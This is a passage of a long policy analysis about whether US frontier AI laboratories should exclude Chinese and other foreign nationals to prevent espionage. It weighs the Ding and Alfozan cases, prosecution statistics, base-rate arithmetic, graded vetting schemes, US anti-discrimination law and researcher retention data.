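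Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, who want to limit Chinese nationals' access to the government's national laboratories, come closest to making this argument in full. According to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), they wrote that the numbers of Chinese visitors "are not small, nor are they incidental", and called them a "systemic exposure" to "an adversary determined to defeat the United States". They also cited China's National Intelligence Law. The officials who suggested in 2026 that foreign staff be barred from frontier models presumably reasoned similarly.

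Intelligence officials have mostly argued for the first two premises. A collection of statements by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) includes a warning about "non-traditional collectors", such as engineers and students, who "oftentimes become unwitting tools" of the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, vetting people for bad intentions would miss many of these collectors. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in January 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. That figure covers the whole economy, and some of those investigations may not have found any wrongdoing.

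Others share the senators' alarm but don't draw the same conclusion. Jon Husted, a Republican senator, said China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit". He and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced four bills in August, but none of them, as described in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, would restrict foreign employees.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he was 90 percent sure China had spies in both companies. He offered no evidence, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告*, a Taiwanese news report. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that Coxon wanted stricter checks on staff but did not want a witch hunt. He expected a ban on Chinese citizens,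 which saddened him because they were his friends. But NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he was open to hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry, which in practice keep many foreigners out.

### How states get at secrets

China and other states almost certainly want these secrets. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets, according to a collection of documents at the University of Southern California. He targeted aviation companies by cultivating their employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained some AI secrets. He explained that an important secret can be just a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*.

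A spy doesn't have to be an employee, though. The Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) studied known cases of Chinese espionage in which it could identify who was responsible and why. Chinese soldiers or officials were directly involved in 49 percent, private Chinese citizens carried out 41 percent, and others, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials, carried out 10 percent. About 46 percent of the incidents involved hacking, which people can do from China whatever a laboratory's hiring policy. The private Chinese citizens may also include many who never worked for an American employer.

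*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, tampering with hardware, and bribing or extorting staff. Exclusion by nationality would make only a few of these harder.

Two recent cases show what insiders at AI companies can do. The first involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Chinese startup offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and that he then founded his own company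 in China. A document he circulated there included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", and only after he had copied the files. Nothing at the trial indicated that his Chinese colleagues worked for the state. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than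 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Supporters of exclusion can rightly reply that a theft for a Chinese startup also reduces America's lead, and Ding's contacts in China gave him a market for what he took. But the evidence at trial indicated that his motive was profit, and an American engineer could have the same motive.

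In the second case, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, in October 2026 with secretly recording conversations at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain unproven. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claim that he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors do not allege in their filing that this person told him to record anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI defendant's Saudi royal contacts*. They later said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

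The prosecutors also acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". But a prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

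Like Alfozan, Ding was a permanent resident. He got his green card in 2021, the year before the copying began, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June would have applied to neither man. A ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped Ding but not Alfozan. To stop both, the government would have had to exclude green-card holders from friendly countries too.

### Does nationality predict espionage?

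China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, is the main legal evidence that nationality matters. Article 7 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. A Chinese engineer in California who refused a request might therefore be breaking Chinese law. But the law is not evidence of how often Chinese agencies make such requests of engineers abroad, and a government can threaten someone's parents without a statute.

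The green-card holder from the earlier examples is still a Chinese citizen, so the law covers her. If she became an American citizen, she would lose her Chinese citizenship under Chinese law, and with it the duty to assist, but China could still put pressure on her through her parents in Beijing. Citizenship is therefore a better guide to who has the legal duty than to whom China can pressure.

The law may matter more for companies than for individuals. Even if Ding stole for purely commercial reasons, the Chinese government could later demand the files from a company that held them. That makes the theft more serious, but the government could just as easily demand files that an American had sold to the same company.

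Officials also cite statistics. According to the Justice Department's *Information About the Department of Justice’s China Initiative* (2020), about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 percent of trade-secret cases had some connection to China. These figures describe who stood to benefit, not the defendants' nationality. A study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, found a lower share. MIT Technology Review reports that the study examined cases from 1996 to 2020 and found that just under half of the defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China. The figures are not directly comparable, since the department counted prosecutions and the study counted people.

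Prosecutions are also a biased sample of spies, because investigators find more offences among the people they watch most closely. According to the Committee of 100 study, prosecutors brought Economic Espionage Act charges disproportionately often against people of Chinese heritage, but convicted a significantly smaller share of them than of other defendants. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review study of 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015, concluded that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be innocent. That estimate is rough, because the study inferred ethnicity from names and innocence from how cases ended. Both studies concern heritage rather than nationality, and many people of Chinese heritage are American citizens, but the findings suggest that Chinese people make up a larger share of the accused than of the guilty.

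Even so, nationality probably has some predictive value. Chinese intelligence officers can more easily approach someone who speaks their language, visits China and has family there. But they also recruit people without those ties, and other governments recruit people too. The Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees with passing users' private information to Saudi Arabia (*Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). The users included critics of the Saudi government, according to the department's page on *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Abouammo, one of the two employees, was an American citizen, and a jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

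China's talent programmes have also sought out foreigners. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes Project 111, which China set up in 2006 to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from leading universities and research institutes. American legislators evidently see their own citizens as a risk too. In August 2026 members of both parties asked the administration to bar American citizens and businesses from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). If laboratories excluded every Chinese national, China would have more reason to recruit Americans.

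### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried looking for spies among people with links to China. It launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so outsiders had to count them. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft for a foreign state. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some of the others were in China, where American courts could not reach them.

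The record was worst for academics. According to The Wire China, the same investigation found about 20 indicted academics, of whom only one was formally accused of stealing secrets and four had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that most faced charges over errors in government paperwork or false statements to investigators, and that more of their cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction. In July 2021 prosecutors abruptly dropped several cases against Chinese scientists. Litigation documents showed that some people in the FBI had doubted whether the scientists had broken the law.

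In a 2023 article in the William & Mary Law Review, Rowe writes that almost all of the professors were convicted of some crime, which is hard to reconcile with the other two counts. But she also found that the government had charged none of them with economic espionage, although people had labelled them spies.

A supporter of exclusion could answer that public prosecutions reveal only what the government can prove without exposing its sources, and that hiding a Chinese grant is itself a warning sign. Both points have some merit. But investigators focused on people with links to China for more than three years and, among academics, mostly found undeclared jobs and funding, as one would expect if such links were weak evidence of espionage.

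The department dropped the initiative after critics said it disproportionately targeted Chinese and Asian American researchers. In testimony to Congress, the Committee of 100 (2021) accepted that Chinese espionage was a "legitimate concern" but said the department's methods did unacceptable damage to innocent Chinese Americans. Some lawyers believe the approach has returned. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor now in private practice, who reported a large rise in investigations of researchers linked to China, most of which had not led to charges.

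### Ten thousand employees and five spies

Even a good test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose American laboratories employ 10,000 foreign nationals, five of whom are spies, and a screen catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. It would flag about 100 innocent people and four or five spies. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

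The screen would flag four or five of the spies and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent employees, or roughly 104 people. Each person flagged would have about a 96 percent chance of being innocent. Firing them all would be a great injustice, but a laboratory could reasonably investigate them more closely.

Blanket exclusion would remove all five spies and all 9,995 innocent people. Compared with the screen, it would cost about 9,900 more innocent people their jobs in order to stop, on average, half a spy. It would also miss every citizen whom a foreign state had recruited. Suppose the laboratories also employ 10,000 Americans, one of whom is a spy:

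| Measure | Spies caught, out of 6 | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Screen foreign staff | 4.5 on average | About 100 flagged |
| Exclude foreign staff | 5 | 9,995 excluded |
| Screen everyone | 5.4 on average | About 200 flagged |

With these numbers, screening everyone would catch more spies than exclusion and do far less harm to innocent people. But it catches more spies only if the screen finds more than about 83 percent of them. A screen that found only half would catch three of the six, while exclusion would still stop five. No laboratory can know whether its screen is good enough, because it cannot count the spies it has missed.

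A background check when Ding joined Google in 2019 might have found nothing, because he began copying files three years later. A laboratory would have to monitor staff after hiring for unusual behaviour, such as large uploads to a private account. How to design such vetting, and how far it can lawfully consider nationality, are separate questions.

### What the laboratories do now

The laboratories have been building the kind of security that applies to staff of every nationality. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises an investigation by the Financial Times:

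- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 a former FBI agent, Aristedes Mahairas, has run its corporate security. It closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces".
- Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and says it runs strict personnel vetting.
- Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that its other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

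These accounts conflict with Coxon's claim that the laboratories do not run background checks on their staff. But the accounts rely heavily on the companies and on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the companies has tested how well the measures work.

Anthropic warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities. A spy with forged papers can claim to be Canadian or American, so a nationality rule would do little to stop this unless the laboratory also checked identities carefully.

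Amodei has also described the computer clusters with strict access controls that Anthropic now requires for its most sensitive training and for running its most sensitive models. According to VietTimes, he wrote that these clusters make weights much harder to steal and that the company planned to move research into similarly secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. RAND had recommended much the same approach to weights, keeping copies on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

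Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, has claimed that Anthropic also avoids hiring Chinese people. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. VietTimes cites a Chinese report that several graduates of a university in Wuhan joined the company in 2026, so Anthropic evidently does not exclude everyone who studied in China.

OpenAI's experience suggests that ordinary precautions can work. Its staff found the recorder during a routine check, then put a camera in the room and filmed Alfozan looking behind the television, according to the FBI. None of this required the company to treat Saudis differently. Alfozan was reportedly its only Saudi employee, so his case can't be used to estimate how likely Saudis are to spy.

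### If one theft could be catastrophic

Supporters of exclusion can accept that it would bar many innocent people and still argue that the harms are unequal. An excluded engineer can find another job, but millions of people might suffer if China stole the weights of a model that could design weapons or disable power grids. On this view, even a small reduction in the chance of theft justifies thousands of wrongful exclusions.

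The reply is valid in principle. Exclusion is worthwhile if the harm from a theft, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, exceeds the cost of exclusion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a frontier model's weights, and that exclusion would lower this to 8 percent, because hackers and recruited citizens would remain. If a theft would do $100 billion of harm, exclusion would prevent an average of $2 billion of harm a year. If each of the 10,000 excluded employees would have produced $1 million a year more than a replacement, exclusion would cost $10 billion a year. A theft would have to do more than $500 billion of harm to justify that cost. Someone who expects AI to decide the next war would put the harm much higher than $100 billion.

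Even if the harm is greater, the reply succeeds only if five other conditions hold. The excluded employees must include people who could access the weights. The foreign state must be unable to replace them easily with hackers or American recruits, and it must have enough computing power to exploit the model before it becomes outdated. The researchers who leave must not help a rival so much that the country loses more than it protects, which depends on where they go. There must also be no measure with fewer drawbacks that would provide most of the same protection.

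This last condition is the hardest to meet for weights. If a single theft could be catastrophic, a laboratory should not give thousands of Americans access to the weights either. It can keep them in a secure cluster and limit access to a few carefully vetted people. Once it has done that, excluding foreign nationals from the rest of the company adds little protection for the weights.

Exclusion is more useful when the secret is know-how, because a laboratory cannot secure what its researchers remember. But a rival usually needs many such secrets, along with chips and skilled staff, to build a comparable model. Losing one secret is therefore much less likely to be catastrophic enough to justify excluding thousands of innocent people.

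## Vetting individuals, and what discrimination law allows

A laboratory that fears espionage can vet each person's ties and conduct instead of excluding a whole nationality. Chinese citizenship is then at most a reason to ask more questions, and an engineer whose answers raise no concern can do the job. Employers also have a legal reason to prefer vetting, because American discrimination law often forbids them to reject someone for being foreign.

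### Matching the checks to the access

Chip makers, defence contractors and other companies that handle controlled technology have long managed foreign staff through technology control plans. In July 2026 Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued in Just Security that frontier laboratories should do the same. BIS looks for plans that cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel would make the screening stricter the more harm a person could do with their access.

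| What the employee can reach | What the laboratory checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no unreleased models | Her immigration status, and whether her name is on a government restricted-party list |
| Unreleased models, or tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks | Also her "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Raw model weights, or the means to disable a model's safeguards | Also foreign influence and financial weakness, through a detailed questionnaire and checks that continue after hiring |

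The term "substantive contacts" comes from the State Department's rules for military technology. It covers regular travel to the countries in question, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass technology on. An American laboratory can screen people for the same contacts, but it cannot use the licence exemption that foreign companies get for employees who pass the screening.

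For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the guidelines that the government uses for security clearances. The government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and one factor it weighs is whether they show a preference for a foreign country. A laboratory adapting the guidelines would have to decide how to apply this factor to employees who are foreign citizens.

Khawam and Schnabel expect logs of staff's exchanges with internal models to deter misuse, help detect violations and provide the records a company needs if it reports a violation to the government. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn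 who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, a log of his questions could have alerted the company, but only if somebody had read it. Software that looked only for weapons secrets would not have flagged questions about travel.

Graded vetting also works only if a company limits what each employee can see. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anyone there with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. Such a company would have to vet most of its engineers closely, or first restrict who can see which parts of the code. OpenAI has reportedly begun to tighten its systems, and one person said a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. The company says it invests heavily in protection against insider threats.

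Under this scheme, the laboratory would examine the Canadian tester's contacts because she tests unreleased models. It would ask the green-card holder and an American colleague the same questions if they used those models. Only people who could move the models' weights would face the strictest checks.

### Help from Washington and an obstacle in California

A week before the June order against Anthropic, President Trump offered laboratories help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The 120-day deadline was 3 October. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the activities these partnerships may include, alongside sharing threat intelligence and holding joint security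 exercises. Vetting help is therefore optional for both agencies and companies.

The government's help could be valuable because a company cannot look up whether a candidate's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. It might also avoid a problem with California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Under the Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell her in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. A spy who read the report would learn what the investigators knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the Act's requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

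An honest candidate has an equally good reason to want the copy, since investigators may have confused her with someone of the same name. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. Or Congress could override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make it harder for a rejected candidate to correct a mistake. If officials recommended against a Chinese engineer without giving reasons, she could not tell whether they had found something or had judged her only by her nationality. A reviewer with access to the secret material could check such cases, but Khawam and Schnabel don't propose one.

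### Britain's approval scheme

Britain has vetted foreign students in sensitive subjects individually since 2007 through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which it extended to researchers in 2021. Applicants need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for certain postgraduate courses or research posts, including some in artificial intelligence. They describe their planned work, education, employment and funding. Officials then judge whether the knowledge could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced military technology.

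Under the scheme, nationality determines who has to apply for a certificate, but not who passes the vetting. Citizens of the United States, Canada, Japan, the EU countries and a few others are exempt. The Beijing applicant would need a certificate to do his doctorate in Britain, while the Canadian tester would be exempt even if she had previously worked for a Chinese military laboratory.

A Chinese graduate student with certain past military links might still prefer the British system. Under Proclamation 10043, the American entry ban on such students, a past link can be enough to exclude him. British officials can also consider what he did there and what he plans to study. But they decide before he arrives, largely by subject, whereas Khawam and Schnabel's scheme depends on what a person can access and continues after hiring. A British certificate is therefore of little help in deciding whether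 its holder should have access to a model's weights three years later.

### Delay, family ties and later threats

Thorough vetting is slow, and a frontier laboratory may finish a model before an investigator finishes checking one candidate's finances. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid delay. DePue, the former OpenAI engineer, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. A laboratory in a hurry might do the checks badly, or quietly prefer candidates who need fewer of them, most of whom would be American. Reserving the slowest checks for a few jobs only partly solves this problem.

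Vetting can also amount to nationality screening. Suppose the green-card holder phones her parents in Beijing every week and visits them every year. Under the State Department's definition, she has continuing contact with Chinese citizens and travels regularly to China. The same is true of most Chinese engineers who are close to their families. If the laboratory rejected everyone with such contacts, it would exclude nearly all Chinese staff while claiming to judge them as individuals.

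The laboratory can avoid this by treating the contacts as a reason to ask more questions. It could ask whether any of her relatives work for the Chinese state, whether she depends on money from China, and whether anyone there has asked about her work. It should ask an American with a business in Shanghai the same questions. If Chinese candidates still failed far more often than others with similar answers, the laboratory would have evidence that the interviewers were judging candidates by their nationality.

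Coercion that begins after hiring is harder to deal with. According to Constantin, Anthropic warns in its securities filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Repeated checks may reveal unexplained money or travel, but an engineer coerced through threats to their parents might have neither.

An employee who is threatened might tell her employer if she expected help, but would probably keep quiet if she expected to lose her job. A laboratory is more likely to hear about threats if it promises to move such employees temporarily to other work without punishing them. It can also require two people to approve any transfer of model weights, so that threatening one of them would not be enough. This rule would also protect against an American employee who had been bribed.

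### Why Congress has more freedom than a state

The Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment covers foreigners living in the United States, but judges apply it much more strictly to states than to Congress. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Congress's decision to let foreigners join one part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, only if they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. The Court reasoned that Congress and the President are responsible for relations with foreigners, so judges should require little more than a rational basis for such rules.

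A state usually needs a compelling reason to treat foreign nationals worse than citizens. Carmen Richardson, a Mexican citizen who had lived in Arizona since 1956, applied for welfare after becoming disabled. Arizona refused because she had not been in the country for 15 years. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down that rule and a Pennsylvania law that denied certain benefits to all foreigners, ruling that saving money for citizens was not a good enough reason. The Court has since let states reserve some public jobs, such as police officer, for citizens. Appeals courts disagree about whether states also need a compelling reason to treat people on temporary visas worse than citizens.

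If California barred Chinese citizens from frontier laboratories, a Chinese citizen with a green card would have a strong constitutional claim, and one on a work visa would have a less certain claim. Both would probably lose if Congress imposed the same ban, unless it also covered Americans of Chinese descent. Judges would treat that broader ban as racial discrimination and apply strict scrutiny to Congress too.

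Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, decided the same day as *Diaz*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the Civil Service Commission, which had barred foreigners from most federal jobs, including janitorial work. The government had defended the rule partly on foreign-policy grounds, but the commission's responsibility was running an efficient civil service. President Gerald Ford then imposed much the same restriction by executive order.

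The Commerce Department would have a stronger position than the commission, because Congress has made it responsible for protecting technology. But that responsibility concerns exports. If the department ordered laboratories to dismiss their foreign staff, or to keep them away from work that involved no controlled technology, *Hampton* would support the argument that the department had exceeded that responsibility.

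### Nationality, citizenship and private employers

Neither *Diaz* nor *Graham* directly restricts a private company, but two federal statutes do. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, meaning the country a person or her ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not in itself prohibit a company from requiring American citizenship, but added that such a rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A laboratory that rejected only Chinese citizens would have great difficulty arguing that its rule did not do so.

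Title VII has a security exception that applies when the government has imposed a national-security requirement on a job under a statute or executive order and the candidate has not met it. A laboratory could rely on this exception if Congress required clearances for everyone who handled frontier model weights, but the laboratory's own concern about spies would not be enough.

The Immigration and Nationality Act separately prohibits discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. The ban protects American citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents usually become eligible for citizenship after five years, and they lose the protection if they do not apply within six months of becoming eligible. Employers may still discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

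The ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect the Canadian tester because she is on a work visa, but Title VII does protect her from discrimination based on national origin. Some courts have also read an older civil-rights statute as barring private employers from refusing contracts to foreigners. In general, though, a laboratory takes a much smaller legal risk by sponsoring no visas than by sponsoring Canadians and turning away equally qualified Chinese candidates.

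These statutes affect vetting as well as exclusion. Under Title VII, a test that disproportionately rejects people of one national origin can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the job requires the test. The Trump administration told federal agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue. A laboratory could more easily defend detailed questions about contacts in China for the few people who can copy model weights than for its accountants.

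### General Motors and the foreign passports

In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after trying to comply with export law in a way that the Justice Department considered discriminatory. The company had a legitimate reason to ask about citizenship and immigration status, because it needed a licence to show controlled technology to some of its workers. It had a separate duty to verify that every new employee could work in the United States. According to the Justice Department, it made two mistakes:

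- Until at least September 2021, it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work.
- From July 2019 to May 2021, it combined the export check with the check on permission to work, and demanded particular documents from new employees who were not citizens.

The passports served no purpose, because General Motors could show controlled technology to permanent residents of any nationality without a licence. Federal law also lets employees choose which of the accepted documents to present as proof that they may work.

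General Motors also had to separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the company's conduct. JURIST's *DOJ reaches $365,000 settlement with General Motors in discrimination dispute* (2023) quotes the department as finding "reasonable cause to believe" there was a pattern of unfair practices.

The department published guidance for other employers at the same time. In *DOJ Issues Guidance on Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* (2023), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that companies cannot use export law as a reason to limit jobs to people of certain citizenships, immigration statuses or national origins. Another law firm, Pillsbury, warned that the department's expectations could make it harder to comply with export controls, and advised companies to have their export and employment lawyers confer.

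A laboratory can check both a new hire's permission to work and her status for licensing purposes if it keeps the two checks separate. After offering a job to a green-card holder with a Chinese passport, it can check her permission to work using whichever accepted documents she chooses. In a separate process, it can ask whether she is a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person granted asylum. Once she has shown permanent residence, it has no licensing reason to ask for her passport. It may still want to ask about her contacts in China for security reasons, but it should then ask everyone who does the same job.

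Copying the aerospace industry can therefore be risky. Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who called for stricter checks on staff, cited the rules that affect SpaceX as a reference point, according to Infobae. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it had refused to consider refugees and people granted asylum for jobs, and had wrongly claimed that export law barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025, after President Trump returned to office, so no court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated.

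### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Congress has created one clear exclusion by nationality, at the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the laboratories' non-public areas. The rule was to take effect on 15 April 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). It exempts American citizens, permanent residents and people involved in certain work against terrorism or the spread of nuclear weapons. The Energy Secretary can also make exceptions case by case.

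This rule is narrower than it first appears. The green-card holder could enter despite being a Chinese citizen, provided she met the site's other requirements. Congress also let officials divide up sites that do both weapons work and basic science, such as the National Ignition Facility, a large laser laboratory. Marco Rubio, then a senator, had proposed a similar ban for all the Energy Department's laboratories. According to Ambrose, Congress instead updated the screening of foreign visitors at all 17 of them. It thus limited the ban to the weapons sites and relied on vetting at the rest. The bill that Senators Cotton and Lee introduced in 2026 would go further.

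Supporters of a ban at AI companies could cite the weapons laboratories as a legally sound precedent. Congress imposed the ban at those laboratories, so courts would review it lightly, and the companies that run the sites can comply without breaking the employment statutes. As policy, that ban would suit a secure cluster that holds model weights better than a whole company. The weapons sites hold secrets that the government already classifies, in areas that most scientists never need to enter, while a frontier laboratory's foreign staff include many of the people who build its product.

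### Does Anthropic avoid hiring Chinese people?

The claim that Anthropic already excludes Chinese staff comes from DePue, who made it on a podcast released on 30 November 2026. According to iFeng's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员称Anthropic“不喜欢招中国人”* (2026), the host asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic still differed and whether people could move between them. DePue replied that many people did, and joked that half the staff of the two companies were dating each other. He then said that OpenAI had more Chinese employees because Anthropic "doesn't like hiring Chinese people". The report mentions no document, figure or rejected candidate to support this, and DePue had worked for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

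Judging by public career histories, a complete ban is very unlikely. *2万亿造富，25位华人员工接住Anthropic泼天富贵* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet published on NetEase, identifies at least 25 current Anthropic employees of Chinese descent, several of whom took their first degrees in mainland China. Some do sensitive work. Yuxiang Wang, who studied in Wuhan, manages interpretability research, and Andy Huang, a Tsinghua University graduate, joined in June 2026 to work on the systems that run the company's models.

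In December Tang Feihu, former head of developer relations at the Chinese AI company Moonshot, announced a move to a similar job at Anthropic, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Kimi前工程师唐飞虎因争议言论离职 转投Anthropic*. That job probably gives less access to secrets than research does, but a company determined to avoid Chinese staff would hardly have recruited from a Chinese competitor.

This evidence doesn't rule out a milder preference. Tech Planet counted people of Chinese descent, some of whom may be American citizens, and 25 people would be a small share of Anthropic's staff. The count also leaves out people whose careers aren't public.

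Even if OpenAI does employ more Chinese people than Anthropic, candidates' own choices could explain part of the difference. Anthropic has called China an adversarial nation and stopped serving Chinese-owned companies abroad. VietTimes reports that Yao Shunyu, who had helped develop one of Anthropic's models, left for Google DeepMind in 2025 partly because of company statements he considered anti-Chinese. Others may have chosen not to apply for similar reasons.

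If Anthropic did reject qualified people because they were Chinese, it would probably be breaking Title VII, and its worries about espionage would be no defence without a government requirement. Comparing its rejection rates for Chinese applicants and similarly qualified applicants from elsewhere would provide much better evidence than a podcast remark or a list of employees, but Anthropic has not published those figures.

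## Where researchers go when access is restricted

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there, despite the investigations and visa restrictions of recent years. But a growing share of China's graduates work in China. Studies of who stayed in the United States leave out people who never came, so high retention doesn't prove that restrictions do little harm.

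### A hundred researchers, six years later

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports where 100 researchers were working in 2025. All had earned their first degree in China and, in 2019, had a paper at the NeurIPS conference and worked at an American university or company. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three worked in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

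Sheehan and Zhuang measured departures, and the rate looks normal. Around 90 percent of Chinese students who came for American doctorates have historically stayed long term. An older study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that 91 percent of Chinese students with AI doctorates were still in the United States five years after graduating. But Sheehan and Zhuang's sample had only 100 people, so if ten of them left for China, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent. They also had no comparison group, such as Indian researchers, so they could not tell whether tension with China had made anyone leave.

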